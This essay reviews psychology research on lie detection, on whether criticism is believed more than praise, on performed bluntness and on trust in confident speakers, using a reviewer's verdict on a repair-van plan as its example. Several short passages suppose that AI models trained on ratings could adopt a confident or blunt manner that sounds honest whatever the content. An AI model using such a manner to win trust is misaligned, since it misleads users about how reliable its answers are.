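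A fairer test is whether observers weight each cue according to how informative it is relative to other cues. By that test, they don't seem to overuse directness. Its link with actual lying is more than three times the average for all cues, while its link with observers' judgments is less than twice the average. Observers give an uncertain voice roughly the right weight. They almost ignore negative statements, which are about as informative as the average cue. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of figures come mostly from different studies.

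Common beliefs about lying are a poor guide to how people judge speakers and to who is actually lying. In a survey of people in 58 countries, the most common belief in 51 of them was that liars behave differently with their eyes. Yet eye contact correlates at only −0.15 with judgments of lying, a weaker link than for most cues in the analysis, and it doesn't correlate with actual lying. The phrase "brutally honest" may express a similar belief, one that people readily repeat but don't apply when they judge a particular speaker.

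### Speakers whom people believe whether or not they lie

Some people look honest even when they lie. In their 2011 article *Sender Demeanor*, Levine and colleagues use "demeanor" to mean how believable a person seems, whether or not they are telling the truth. They assembled some sets of recordings in which the honest-looking speakers told the truth and the dishonest-looking ones lied, and other sets in which this was reversed. The difference between the two kinds of set explained up to 98% of the variation in observers' accuracy, partly because the researchers chose recordings that made the contrast extreme. The result still shows that the same observers can seem good or bad at detecting lies depending on which speakers they see.

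The believable speakers in this research came across as confident, friendly and involved, and gave plausible explanations. The less believable ones seemed hesitant, tense or unsure. The believable speakers seemed self-assured, as blunt people do, but not harsh.

Physical appearance can have a similar effect. In the studies that Hartwig and Bond pooled, observers were more inclined to believe adults with babyish faces (−0.37, from 14 samples) and attractive people (−0.25, from 20 samples). Attractiveness was almost unrelated to actual lying (−0.02).

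Bond and DePaulo found that speakers with a strong reason to be convincing look more deceptive, even when they are honest. They suggest that observers imagine liars as anxious and guilty, and that a truthful person under pressure can look the same way. Some blunt people may escape this suspicion because they don't mind whether anyone believes them. But the results for indifference suggest that this doesn't help if they also seem not to care about what they are saying.

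An AI model may have something like a demeanor, because training gives it a usual manner that can be the same in correct and incorrect answers. If that manner is direct and assured, a reader may find the model believable in general without being better able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. In that case, how honest two models sound would be a poor guide to which one is more honest.

### From recorded statements to written reviews

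The speakers in these experiments mostly describe events they have witnessed or opinions they hold, and rarely evaluate something the observer has made. This matters most for the finding on negative statements. A listener has reason to trust criticism when a kinder speaker would have softened it, as in the example of Ann and the bad poem. That reason is weak when a stranger on a recording complains about a third party, because the speaker isn't risking the observer's goodwill and the observer has no reason to suspect flattery. The experiments therefore count against the idea that people trust negative talk in general, but they barely test whether people trust a critic. Experiments that vary only whether a claim is worded positively or negatively come closer to testing that.

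Bond and DePaulo discuss hurtful truths as part of their theory, not as an experimental result. They suggest that people admire truthfulness most when it goes against the speaker's interest, and that volunteering a hurtful truth is ethically dubious. A listener could believe every word of a harsh review and still think less of the reviewer. Studies that collect only a general rating of the speaker would not separate belief from disapproval.

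The medium is different too. About two-thirds of the groups that Bond and DePaulo analyzed saw and heard the speaker, and most of the others had either the picture or the sound. Some of the most influential cues, including an uncertain voice and a pleasant face (−0.44), are absent from writing. According to the encyclopedia entry *Deception Detection Accuracy*, people detect lies only slightly better than chance in text as well, but that doesn't show which cues they use when they can't hear a voice. Readers may treat "will" like a steady voice and "may" like a wavering one, but researchers would have to test this on written answers.

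A direct manner also doesn't rule out honest mistakes. Hartwig and Bond suggest that liars sound uncertain because they know less about the events they describe, feel less attached to their claims, or worry that someone will disprove them. A person who has misread a permit fee has none of these problems and will sound as direct as someone who has read it correctly.

The reasons people sound evasive when they lie may not apply to a language model. A person who invents a story has to keep it consistent while hiding discomfort, but developers can train a model to write plainly and confidently whatever the content. Directness could then stop being a useful sign of truthfulness while readers go on trusting it. The lie-detection studies can't show whether this happens, because their speakers were human.

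How long readers would keep trusting a blunt chatbot depends partly on what they later learn about its answers. Hartwig and Bond speculate that people's intuitions about lying are fairly sound because, in everyday life, people find out often enough who was telling the truth. That experience comes from dealing with other people. A user who never checks a chatbot's answers gets no such feedback, and so can't learn from it that directness means something different, or nothing, when it comes from a machine.

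## Is criticism believed more readily than praise?

It is hard to isolate the effect of an unfavourable remark in lie-detection studies because the speakers also differ in voice, face and manner. Other experiments isolate it better. Some give people the same statistic in favourable or unfavourable wording and ask whether it is true. Others show people a positive or negative review and ask what they think of the reviewer. Early results suggested that people find bad news truer than good news and harsh critics cleverer than kind ones. Later experiments often found that people were no more likely to believe bad news, and when researchers asked about honesty or motives rather than intelligence, people usually rated critics lower than those who gave praise.

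### One fact in two wordings

Suppose 30 of every 100 small repair businesses close within two years. A reviewer could tell the founder that 30% close or that 70% survive. *Sad, thus true* (Hilbig, 2009) reports three experiments on whether people believe one kind of wording more than the other.

In one of three experiments, half the participants read that 80% of German marriages last 10 years or longer, and the other half read that 20% of couples divorce within 10 years. Participants rated how true the statement was on a four-point scale. According to Pacific Standard's *Sad But True*, two of the experiments were online surveys and the third used an ordinary questionnaire. In all three, people found the unfavourable wording truer. *Less Than I Expected and oh so True* (Jaffé and Greifeneder, 2019) reports a difference of between 0.60 and 0.82 standard deviations. Even at 0.60, a typical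 reader of the unfavourable wording finds it truer than roughly 73% of the other group find the favourable wording.

Hilbig suggested that negative information draws more attention, and that thinking harder about a message can make it more persuasive, but cautioned that the mechanism was "by no means clear". In later work, Hilbig concluded that the wording affects people's guesses and not their knowledge. For example, people who don't know the divorce rate are more inclined to guess "true" when the statement mentions divorce.

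Another possible explanation, closer to the reasoning about flattery, is that people suspect someone who brings good news of trying to persuade them. Jaffé and Greifeneder cite Koch and Peter's 2017 experiments on political messages, in which positive wording could make a message seem less true and the politician less trustworthy. If suspicion is the cause, the effect should depend on who is speaking and what they stand to gain, and it should be weaker for a statistic with no obvious author.

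### Attempts to repeat the result

Jaffé and Greifeneder expected to replicate Hilbig's result with new statements. They wrote eight true but unfavourable statements about women in German-speaking countries, such as "30% of German-speaking women text while driving a car", and a favourable counterpart to each. Each of 182 students then judged either the favourable or the unfavourable set. The students judged 56% of the favourable statements true and 50% of the unfavourable ones, the opposite of what Hilbig found.

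To find out why, the researchers asked 81 other students to guess the percentages. Unfavourable wording had tended to be more convincing when the truth was less bad than people expected. The researchers then changed the figures so that every unfavourable statement gave a lower number than people had guessed. For instance, they changed the share of women who die from cardiovascular disease to 10%, when the average guess was about 23%. With these figures, a new group of 114 people judged 55% of the unfavourable statements true and 43% of the favourable ones.

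In a final experiment with 234 people, the researchers set the numbers either well below or well above what people expected. Participants judged 57% of the unfavourable statements true when the numbers were low and 45% when they were high. For favourable statements, the numbers made no difference (54% and 55%).

Jaffé and Greifeneder suggest that people want to believe the world is better than they thought, which would make an unfavourable statement most believable when it is really good news. This can't be the whole explanation, because "90% do not die from cardiovascular diseases" is just as good news as "10% die from cardiovascular diseases", yet people believed the favourable statements less. People might instead find small numbers more cautious than large ones, which would help the unfavourable version in this example and in Hilbig's example about divorce. But that doesn't fit all the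 results either, because small numbers did not make the favourable statements more believable in the final experiment.

In *Negative Is True Here and Now* (Jaffé and Greifeneder, 2020), the same researchers tested whether distance matters. They started from a theory that people give more weight to the good side of distant things and the bad side of nearby things. If the theory is right, Germans should be more likely to believe an unfavourable statement about Germany than one about a faraway country.

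In their first study, 58 people judged slightly adjusted versions of Hilbig's own statements. Participants judged 56% of the unfavourable statements true and 44% of the favourable ones, which replicated Hilbig's effect, but distance didn't change it. The effect was missing for four of the ten statements about Germany. A second study of 81 people found the predicted pattern, but the researchers had chosen statements that already showed it, so they treat the result as weak support.

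Their third study is the best test of the three. The journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data. They wrote 56 new statements that were about equally true of Germany and Ireland, and balanced the percentages so that unfavourable statements no longer tended to have the smaller numbers. Then 134 people living in Germany judged the statements. Half of these people read the statements as being about Germany, and the other half as being about Ireland.

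| Statements about | Unfavourable wording judged true | Favourable wording judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 65% | 62% |
| Ireland | 58% | 62% |

Overall, people believed favourable and unfavourable wording almost equally, so the study doesn't support the idea that people generally believe unfavourable wording more. The effect of wording differed between the countries, as predicted, but the effect for Germany alone could easily be due to chance. The effect for Ireland was significant in the main analysis but not in a second one that allowed for differences between individual statements. The researchers also acknowledge that Germans may believe good things about Ireland because they think well of it.

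### The word "not"

Some of the original effect may have come from grammar. A writer can make a statement unfavourable by naming something bad ("dissatisfied") or by denying something good ("not satisfied"), and the early experiments mixed the two. Jaffé and Greifeneder separated them in the five studies of *Negative or Negated, Thus True* (2021).

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Names something good | 39% are satisfied with their looks | 61% are not satisfied with their looks |
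| Names something bad | 61% are dissatisfied with their looks | 39% are not dissatisfied with their looks |

The two statements about the 61% should seem truest if people believe bad news more, while the two in the right-hand column should seem truest if people respond to negation. The researchers found some evidence for both effects, but the effect of negation was more stable.

*Negated and thus true* (Kern, 2022) proposes that people find "not satisfied" more plausible than "satisfied" because it applies to more people. In a test of this explanation, participants read about people with varying degrees of satisfaction and chose which statement matched each one. For people who were only partly or sometimes satisfied, they more often chose "not satisfied". This is a sensible way to read the words, so people who find the negated statement more plausible may not be making a mistake. All the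 studies were in German, however, and negation works differently in other languages.

For the repair van, "it will not make a profit" is a safer claim than "it will lose money", because it would also be true if the van broke even. A reader who finds the safer claim more believable isn't believing it because it is critical. A favourable reviewer could gain the same advantage by saying the plan "does not have a serious flaw".

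### Critics who seem clever

All of these experiments used anonymous statistics, with no critic whom participants could trust or distrust. The psychologist Teresa Amabile studied the critic in *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983). The Dish (2014) quotes a column in which Amabile describes the procedure. She took excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews by the same person, removed the reviewer's name, and edited each excerpt to produce a positive and a negative version. Fifty-five students read the excerpts and thought the writer of the negative versions was smarter "by a lot", but also "less warm and more cruel".

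The published abstract reproduced in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* describes two studies that used real and edited review excerpts. Participants considered negative reviewers more intelligent, competent and expert than positive ones, but less likeable. They did so even when independent judges thought the positive review was better and more forceful. This suggests that the unfavourable verdict itself, rather than forceful writing, made the critics seem clever.

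Readers may have some reason to connect low marks with expertise. Reviewing earlier research in *Are Critics More Credible*, Kim and Goodman (2023) note that experts are more likely than the general public to give low evaluations because they have higher standards and notice more differences in quality. But severe judges aren't always accurate. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* summarizes a study by Justin Berg in which circus professionals predicted how audiences would respond to new acts. Managers, who decide which acts go into production, did no better than laypeople and underestimated the most novel acts in particular. People who created acts judged their colleagues' work more accurately.

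Amabile's abstract reports ratings of intelligence, competence, expertise and likeability, but not honesty, so the result is not evidence that harsh people seem honest. A reader can think a critic is brilliant and still suspect them of acting on a grudge.

Criticism could still be more believable indirectly, because observers in lie-detection studies tended to believe speakers who seemed competent. But they also tended to believe friendly speakers, and Amabile's negative reviewers seemed unfriendly. Amabile's ratings can't show which influence would be stronger, so answering that would take an experiment that measures credibility directly.

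No direct replication of Amabile's experiments appears to exist. Even in the 1983 abstract, Amabile acknowledged earlier research with apparently contradictory results and contrasted it with her own method. The best later evidence comes from Kim and Goodman's working paper on how credible people find online product reviewers.

### Critics who seem less credible

Kim and Goodman ran twelve studies and reported a thirteenth that found no significant difference. In one, 347 undergraduates read either a five-star review praising a blender or a one-star review criticizing it. Both reviews covered the same topics and used the same vocabulary. The students rated how credible, expert, unbiased, trustworthy and honest the reviewer was, giving the critical reviewer an average of 3.60 and the positive reviewer 4.31. Across eight further studies, including the one without a significant result, critics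 scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on average.

The researchers tested several explanations for why critics seemed less credible than admirers. Someone who complains about a bottle of wine might look like a poor judge for having bought it, so some participants read a review by a person who had won the wine instead. Participants still found the critic less credible. A "Verified Park Ranger" badge made reviewers of hiking trails more credible, but it helped critics and admirers about equally. Neither reminding participants that many Amazon reviews are fake nor asking them to look for products to avoid changed the gap.

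It did matter whether people expected a good review. Most online ratings are high, so a negative review usually goes against expectations. In one study, the researchers compared two products that people expected to have good ratings with two services that they expected to have bad ones. In another, they told some participants that a vacuum cleaner came from a new brand, which people would have no firm expectations about.

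| Subject of the review | Credibility of critic | Credibility of admirer |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries and chocolates | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Public parking and driver's license offices | 4.21 | 4.24 |
| Vacuum cleaner, brand not described | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| Vacuum cleaner, new brand | 4.22 | 4.07 |

Critics were significantly less credible than admirers in the first and third rows, with no reliable difference in the other two. So people don't seem to distrust criticism as such, but even when they expected criticism, the critic had no significant advantage over the admirer.

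This seems to contradict the evidence on statements against interest, where saying something unexpected made a speaker seem more sincere. The results may differ because the expectations had different sources. People expected the lawyer running for mayor to follow self-interest, but they expect a good review of chocolates because most chocolates are good. A bad review therefore gives them a reason to think the critic is wrong.

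Kim and Goodman's participants may have been reasoning this way, but the ratings don't show whether they were, because the researchers averaged the answers about honesty with those about expertise and bias. A critic could have seemed entirely honest and still received a low score for knowing little about blenders. When an AI rater judges something "more honest", that judgment may similarly combine honesty with other qualities.

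In their last study, 420 undergraduates read either a two-star or a four-star review of a hiking trail. They again found the critical reviewer less credible than the favourable one (3.61 against 4.47), and the difference was larger on a combined measure of how likable, competent and warm the reviewer seemed (3.15 against 4.61). Participants then read the same person's favourable review of another trail. Those who had found the reviewer less credible tended to be less interested in the second trail, so criticising one thing may also make a reviewer's later praise less effective.

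### Bad news for the listener

Readers of a blender review have little reason to take it personally, but the founder has a reason to take the scathing review of the repair van that way. Research on bad news suggests that people who take it personally think worse of whoever delivers it.

People might dislike a critic for a good reason, such as suspecting that the critic is biased against them. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on whether people also dislike someone who merely passes on bad news (The Psychologist). In the first, another person told participants whether they had won $2 in a random draw (Ladders, *this study just proved how true this old and popular saying really*). Losers liked the messenger less than winners did, even though the messenger had no influence on the draw.

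Participants disliked the person who delivered bad news, but not someone who was merely present when it arrived. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected, and it was not just a reaction to hearing something they disagreed with. John and colleagues argue that people want to make sense of chance events, and do so partly by treating a person close to the event as though that person had wanted it to happen.

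The experiments on motives support this explanation. The more participants disliked the messenger, the more they tended to think the messenger had meant them harm. In a scenario about a skin biopsy, people who received a cancer diagnosis liked the doctor less than people who received better news, and they also thought the doctor had wished for the bad result. This correlation alone doesn't show that suspecting bad motives causes the dislike, since people may also invent bad motives for someone they already dislike. But two more experiments varied what participants knew about the messenger's motives, and participants disliked the messenger less when they knew the messenger meant well. In the blog post *The Bearer of Bad News*, jdt writes that an apology or an expression of sympathy wasn't enough, and recommends making one's good intentions explicit.

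Participants who disliked the messenger may still have believed the news. Someone can dislike the person who announces that they lost a draw and still accept that they lost, and a patient who resents a doctor over a diagnosis may start treatment the same day.

Suspicion of bad motives could still affect belief when the bad news is an opinion, because an opinion depends on the speaker's judgment in a way that a lottery result does not. If a founder thinks a scathing reviewer wanted the business to fail, the founder has reason to discount the criticism, as they would if it came from a rival who would have criticized any plan. Harshness would then make the reviewer seem less honest. Evidence of good intentions should restore some trust in the reviewer as well as make them more likable, but the experiments establish only the effect on liking.

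### Founders and raters

Participants found critics less likable in the studies by Amabile and by Kim and Goodman, and found people who delivered bad news less likable in the experiments by John and colleagues. People therefore seem to dislike someone who delivers an unfavourable message, whether or not it concerns them. But it isn't clear that they think less of that person's judgment.

Neither Amabile's participants nor Kim and Goodman's had any connection with the thing under review, so the difference between insiders and outsiders can't explain why Amabile's critics seemed more expert while Kim and Goodman's seemed less credible. The questions explain part of the contrast, since Amabile asked about intelligence and Kim and Goodman's scale included honesty and trustworthiness. But both asked about expertise, so something else probably matters too. Perhaps readers expect a book critic to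 find fault and see skill in doing it well, while they expect a shopper to be satisfied and see a complaint as a sign of an unusual experience. The park ranger's badge is slight evidence against this idea, because it marked the reviewer as an expert, but negative reviewers still seemed less credible. A better test would present the same negative review as the work of a professional critic or an ordinary customer, and ask separately about intelligence, expertise and honesty.

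These experiments help distinguish the founder's position from an AI rater's. The founder is the target of the criticism and may be hoping for good news, and so has more reason to resent the reviewer. The rater has no such stake and could be impressed by a scathing review, as Amabile's students were. But a rater who expects most plans to be reasonable might doubt the harsh verdict, as Kim and Goodman's participants doubted complaints about chocolates.

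People don't always prefer to believe praise of themselves, either. Those with power over others have reason to suspect that a compliment is an attempt to win favour. *Poisoned Praise*, whose full title includes the phrase "discounted praise backfires", tested whether powerful people discount praise more than others do and think worse of the subordinates who offer it. Criticism can then become more credible than praise simply because praise has lost so much credibility.

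People's existing opinions of themselves also affect whether they believe criticism. In 1975, the psychologist J. Sidney Shrauger suggested that studies of how people with a low opinion of themselves respond to feedback conflicted because they measured different things. When researchers asked how well the feedback described them, such people tended to favour feedback that matched their own view, even if it was unfavourable. On some other measures, they responded better to praise. A founder who already doubts the plan may therefore find the scathing review accurate and still wish for the kinder one.

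## Can people gain trust by acting candid?

If harsh reviewers seem cleverer than kind ones, as they did to Amabile's students, people who want to look clever have a reason to be harsh. Similarly, people who want to look honest have a reason to be blunt if listeners trust blunt speakers. Performed candor is a blunt manner that a speaker adopts for the impression it makes, regardless of what evidence the speaker has. Experiments suggest that people do become harsher when they want to impress, and that rude or rule-breaking speech can make a speaker seem authentic. But the gain depends heavily on the audience, and listeners can find a speaker authentic without believing what the speaker says.

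### Harshness for an audience

In 1982, Amabile and Glazebrook published two experiments on what makes people judge others' work harshly. According to Progress Focused's summary, raters became more negative when they felt unsure of their intellectual standing or expected an audience of higher status than themselves. An audience's status doesn't affect the quality of the work, so some of the harshness must have come from the raters' own situation. Gibson and Oberlander (2008) call this kind of fault-finding "hypercriticism" and treat it as an indirect way of trying to appear smart.

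Amabile and Glazebrook didn't test whether the harsher raters looked smarter. Amabile's 1983 study doesn't answer this either, because Amabile had edited the reviews, so the reviewers weren't trying to impress anyone. Being harsh to look smart may well work, but neither study tested it, and both were about looking intelligent, not honest.

A person who gives a harsh verdict to impress others may believe it. *Trying to create an impression can alter your perception of others* (Jarrett, 2010) describes five experiments by Gibson and Elizabeth Poposki. Students watched a short film and then discussed it over a webcam with someone secretly working for the researchers. The researchers told half the students to make a particular impression, and those students tended to see less of the intended trait in the other person. A reviewer who wants to look clever might similarly come to think that a founder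 is not very clever. The scathing review would then be sincere, even though vanity had produced it, and a listener looking for signs of pretence would find none.

### Impolite words and independence

Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino (2019), in *Tell It Like It Is*, tested whether speakers seem more authentic when they ignore norms of politeness. They studied politically correct language, which they define as language meant to seem considerate of people's feelings, especially those of disadvantaged groups. They measured authenticity narrowly, mainly by asking participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much other people influence the speaker, with a low score counting as authentic.

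In one experiment, 305 people read a statement in which a senator called for a national conversation about a group of people. In the version about immigration, the senator spoke of either "undocumented immigrants" or "illegals". Across three such topics, participants thought the senator who used the less polite label was less easily influenced (3.77 against 4.46) but also less warm (3.60 against 4.31). The label made no difference to how competent the senator seemed.

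The label may not explain the whole difference. The polite senator introduced it with "I think the appropriate term for them is", while the other said "I think we all know that I'm talking about". A speaker who looks for the appropriate term is openly paying attention to what others expect, so participants had a reason beyond the label to think this senator was easier to influence.

These results could mean that impolite speakers gain authenticity or that polite speakers lose it. In a follow-up with 430 people and real politicians, the researchers added a group who read only the politician's biography. This group gave an average influence score of 4.17. The score was about the same after a polite statement (4.02) but lower after an impolite one (3.53). Impolite language therefore made politicians seem more independent than saying nothing did.

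A speaker can resist influence and still be dishonest. In the first experiment, Rosenblum and Schroeder's team also asked participants whether the senator seemed honest, kept their word and would make good decisions, and averaged the answers into a trust score. Participants trusted the polite senator more overall, but the results differed by politics. Conservatives trusted the impolite senator more, by 0.56 standard deviations, while liberals trusted that senator less, by 0.25. But the two versions also expressed different opinions: one praised immigrants as hard workers and the other warned that they might take jobs from "real Americans". Participants may therefore have trusted the senator they agreed with.

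It also matters whom the speaker insults. In a later experiment with 801 people, the politician used either polite or insulting names for various groups. Liberals sympathized more with some of these groups, such as undocumented immigrants, and conservatives with others, such as poor white people in rural areas. When the politician insulted a group that conservatives sympathized with more, liberals found the politician more independent, while conservatives saw almost no difference. But insulting a group that liberals sympathized with more made the politician seem more independent to both sides, so sympathy for the target explains only part of the pattern.

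The experiment closest to testing performed candor used live political debates. The researchers told one person in each pair to speak in either a politically correct or a politically incorrect way, and gave the other person no instructions. The uninstructed partners thought the politically correct speakers were easier to persuade, but both groups of speakers reported being persuaded to a similar degree. In lens model terms, the partners used politically incorrect language as a cue to stubbornness, though it had little or no validity.

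In ordinary life, people who choose to speak rudely might really be harder to persuade. The instructions may have removed that connection, but acting rude removes it too, so the debates show what can happen when listeners make the usual inference about someone who is acting. Participants in another of the experiments found impolite statements less strategic than polite ones, which suggests why listeners may not notice when someone is being rude strategically.

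After other researchers questioned data in some of Gino's papers, Rosenblum and Schroeder audited this one. According to their statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data, Gino did not collect or analyse any data for this paper. They found reporting errors in two experiments, including the one with live debates, but correcting them did not change which results were statistically significant.

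### An obvious lie that seems authentic

Impolite labels are hard to call true or false, so the label experiments can't show what happens when a speaker sounds candid but is wrong about the facts. Hahl, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2018), in *The Authentic Appeal of the Lying Demagogue*, consider an extreme case, in which voters find a politician authentic even though they know he or she is lying.

Their explanation starts by distinguishing two kinds of lie. A special-access lie concerns something the speaker is in a privileged position to know, such as whether they had an affair. The liar hopes to deceive people by relying on their expectation that speakers tell the truth. A common-knowledge lie concerns facts open to everyone. In the pure case, the listeners know the statement is false, and the speaker knows that they know. Such a lie can't deceive them, but it shows that the speaker is willing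 to break the rule against lying in public.

Hahl and colleagues define an authentic person as someone who is what they claim to be. A politician who tells a common-knowledge lie makes an explicit claim that is false, but may also be making an implicit one, such as "I am on your side against the people in charge." The lie can support the implicit claim because it offends the establishment and so makes it harder for the politician to win acceptance there later. Listeners can then see the politician as authentic despite the lie, because they are judging the politician's loyalty rather than the statement. Zuckerman Sivan told MIT Sloan that anti-establishment listeners hear an underlying message that the establishment is illegitimate.

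As with a statement against interest, listeners trust a speaker who seems to have given something up. But the politician's lost respectability is evidence of commitment to a group, whereas the van dealer's lost sale was evidence that the dealer believed the advice. Listeners can accept the politician's commitment without thinking that the politician believes the statement.

To test the theory, the researchers invented a student election whose main issue was a campus ban on alcohol. They recruited 424 people for one experiment and 400 for another, and used a fake personality test to persuade each participant that they were the same type of person as one of the candidates. Some participants also read about a grievance. In the first experiment, the incumbent had ignored a student's request for help with financial aid. In the second, the college administration seemed to favour newcomers over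 the college's traditional students.

The candidate who opposed the ban then dismissed research linking alcohol to sexual assault, saying that no peer-reviewed journal had published it. Some participants had read that this was true. Others had read that a journal had published the research, and they also saw the candidate accuse the researchers of having a "radical feminist agenda". The table shows how authentic the candidate seemed to participants of the same personality type, on a scale from 1 to 7.

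| Experiment | Grievance? | Truthful candidate | Lying candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 3.68 | 5.61 |
| First | No | 4.46 | 3.46 |
| Second | Yes | 4.71 | 5.22 |
| Second | No | 4.72 | 3.68 |

The lying candidate seemed more authentic than the truthful one only to supporters with a grievance, so loyalty to a candidate was not enough to produce the effect. The liar's advantage among these supporters was much smaller in the second experiment. Participants who shared a type with the opponent never found the liar more authentic.

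The table combines the effects of the lie and the insult, but the first experiment also included groups that saw only one of them. Among supporters with a grievance, either one made the candidate seem more authentic, though less so than both together. These supporters still rated the liar as slightly less considerate than the truthful candidate (3.07 against 3.36).

Hahl and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Eight days after the 2016 US presidential election, they surveyed 402 people, including 186 who had voted for Donald Trump. They showed respondents a tweet in which Trump said the Chinese had created the concept of global warming to harm American manufacturing, and told them the claim was false. Of the Trump voters, 69% rated the tweet as highly false and 5% as highly true, yet 62% rated Trump as highly authentic. These voters rated his authenticity somewhat higher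 than his sincerity. The more they saw the tweet as a challenge to the elite, the more authentic they found him (a correlation of 0.36).

The sample did not represent Trump voters in general, and the researchers had just told participants that the tweet was false, so the 69% may overstate how many voters had recognized this for themselves. The correlation could also arise because people who already admired Trump looked for a respectable reason to excuse the tweet. The experiments are better evidence that a grievance can cause the effect, because the researchers assigned the grievances at random.

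### Does swearing go with honesty?

Swearing is a useful test case because it breaks a norm of politeness and researchers can count it. People seem to associate swear words with deceit but also to find testimony more credible when it contains them. *Frankly, we do give a damn* (Feldman, Lian and colleagues, 2017) cites the same earlier research for both findings. The second finding concerns cue use. To study cue validity, Feldman's team looked for a link between swearing and honesty itself, and reported one in each of three studies.

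In the first study, 276 people listed the swear words they used most and answered a 12-question "lie scale". One question asks whether all your habits are good and desirable. Hardly anyone can truthfully say yes, so the scale counts "yes" as a probable lie. People who listed more swear words lied less by this measure (a correlation of 0.20), as did those who said they swore more often (0.34).

De Vries, Hilbig and colleagues, in *Honest People Tend to Use Less—Not More—Profanity* (2018), dispute what the lie scale measures. Some people really keep their promises and have good habits, so they answer "yes" truthfully. If most high scorers are like this, a high score is a sign of honesty, and the study's result means the opposite of what Feldman and colleagues concluded. To support this reading, they cite research on how such scores relate to other personality traits, and on whether people's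 self-descriptions match those given by acquaintances, who have less reason to exaggerate the person's virtues. In a passage quoted in Discover's *People Who Swear Are More Honest*, they conclude that the link between swearing and honesty as a trait is probably negative.

The dispute concerns only the first study, but the other two are also weak evidence. In the second, Feldman and colleagues counted words in the status updates of 73,789 Facebook users. They estimated honesty with a formula based on Newman and colleagues' work on true and false statements. In that formula, words such as "I" and "but" are signs of truth, and negative words are signs of lying. Swearing correlated with estimated honesty at 0.20, but the researchers had changed the formula to count only words for anxiety instead of all negative emotions. With the original formula, the correlation was 0.02.

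The change was sensible because people swear mostly in anger, so a formula that treats angry words as signs of lying will tend to mark swearers as liars. But the result depends on that change, and nobody checked whether any of the updates were true. People who write about their feelings may swear more and say "I" more, in which case the formula would rate them as honest because of what they write about.

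The third study found that American states with more swearing on Facebook scored higher on an index of integrity (a correlation of 0.35). The index covers things like ethics commissions and the accountability of state governments. A state can have strict rules for its officials without its residents being unusually honest, and a correlation between states doesn't show that the people who swear are the honest ones.

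It is therefore unknown how well swearing indicates honesty, or even whether people who swear are more or less honest than others. Feldman and colleagues caution that they measured mild attempts to look good, not serious dishonesty. Even if people who swear out of habit were slightly more honest than others, a salesperson who started swearing to win customers' trust would not become more honest, so the link would not help customers spot the act.

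Swearing can also sound honest for a simpler reason. Participants in the first study gave fairly high ratings to expressing negative emotions and being more honest about their feelings as reasons for swearing. A reviewer who swears at the repair-van plan may be showing real irritation, but the founder can't learn from it whether the permit fee is weekly or monthly.

### When the act pays

Acting candid wins over some listeners but puts off others. In Rosenblum and colleagues' first experiment, conservatives were more willing to vote for or otherwise support the impolite senator than the polite one (3.84 against 2.86 on a seven-point scale), while liberals were less willing (2.39 against 2.97). The tactic therefore suits a speaker who needs strong support from people with a shared grievance, but it is riskier for one who needs everyone's goodwill, because impolite speakers usually seem colder.

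In these experiments, the target of the harsh words was almost always absent. Participants heard a politician insult immigrants or researchers, and could admire the politician's nerve without being hurt. The founder, whose own plan is being criticized, can't do that so easily. A reviewer who wanted to seem authentic might do better to agree with the founder and harshly criticize the bank that refused a loan, because the reviewer would then sound blunt while telling the founder what they wanted to hear.

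Few people seem to know that acting candid can gain trust. Rosenblum and colleagues asked 100 people how politically correct language would affect the impression they made. Only 22% expected it to make them seem less authentic, and 38% expected the opposite. But speakers can find a style that works without knowing why it works, by trying several and keeping the one that audiences reward. Political campaigns can do this with speeches, and AI developers do something similar when they train models on ratings.

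Checking the facts would not always protect listeners. In the experiments on labels, listeners could not check the choice of word against any fact. In the student election, the researchers had already told participants whether a journal had published the research. Those with a grievance still found the lying candidate more authentic, presumably because that fact didn't bear on whose side the candidate was on. However, the researchers asked for impressions of the candidate and did not measure whether the candidate's statement changed what participants believed about the research. Participants who found the liar authentic may still have known the truth.

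In the founder's case, the scathing review's false claim is easy to check, but nobody has told the founder the answer. These experiments tested those two conditions separately. A listener in that position may never check the claim, especially if the reviewer sounds certain.

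## Do people take confidence for truthfulness?

The scathing review of the repair van is both more critical and more confident than the mild one. People tend to believe confident speakers, but mainly when listeners have no better way to judge them. Once listeners learn that a confident speaker was wrong, they often trust that speaker less than a hesitant one who made the same mistake. A rater who never finds out whether a review was right can't make this correction.

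### Why people trust confidence

Psychologists call the habit of treating a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains why it makes sense, using the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava has heard from her sister that one is much better, while Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava sounds surer than Ben, he does well to follow her, even if she never gives her reason.

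Taking confidence as a sign of truthfulness works if speakers sound confident in proportion to their evidence, and if speaker and listener want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may confidently promise that a car will last five more years, but the buyer has little reason to trust that confidence, because the dealer gains from the sale whether or not the car lasts.

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs of people who earned money for identifying the same target. In the first experiment, the target was one of nine photographed faces. One partner had a police-style composite that closely resembled the target, and the other had a composite that resembled nobody in particular. They could talk but couldn't see each other's composites. In a pilot study, people with a good composite had picked the right face 73% of the time, with an average confidence of 71% when they did. Those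 with a poor one had picked a wrong face 93% of the time, with an average confidence of 38%. Confidence was therefore a valid cue in this task, and the experiment confirmed that better evidence made people more confident and more persuasive.

A later experiment, with geometric shapes, found similar effects whether the pairs talked face to face or sent instant messages. Lie-detection studies found that people trust speakers less when their voices sound uncertain. The instant-messaging result suggests that words alone can also convey confidence, which matters for written AI answers.

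Outside such experiments, speakers often have aims that their listeners don't share. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* concludes that trusting confident people can be justified when everyone shares a goal, such as choosing the best job applicant, but leaves listeners vulnerable to people who fake confidence. Advisers may also want to look competent. Van Zant's *Strategically overconfident (to a fault)* (2022) attributes their confidence partly to self-promotion, which would make that confidence a form of performed candor.

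MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* that listeners care about calibration, the match between how confident speakers are and how often they are right, and don't rely only on a simple heuristic. In their view, listeners trust a confident stranger because they presume the stranger is well calibrated, but they drop that presumption when they get evidence against it.

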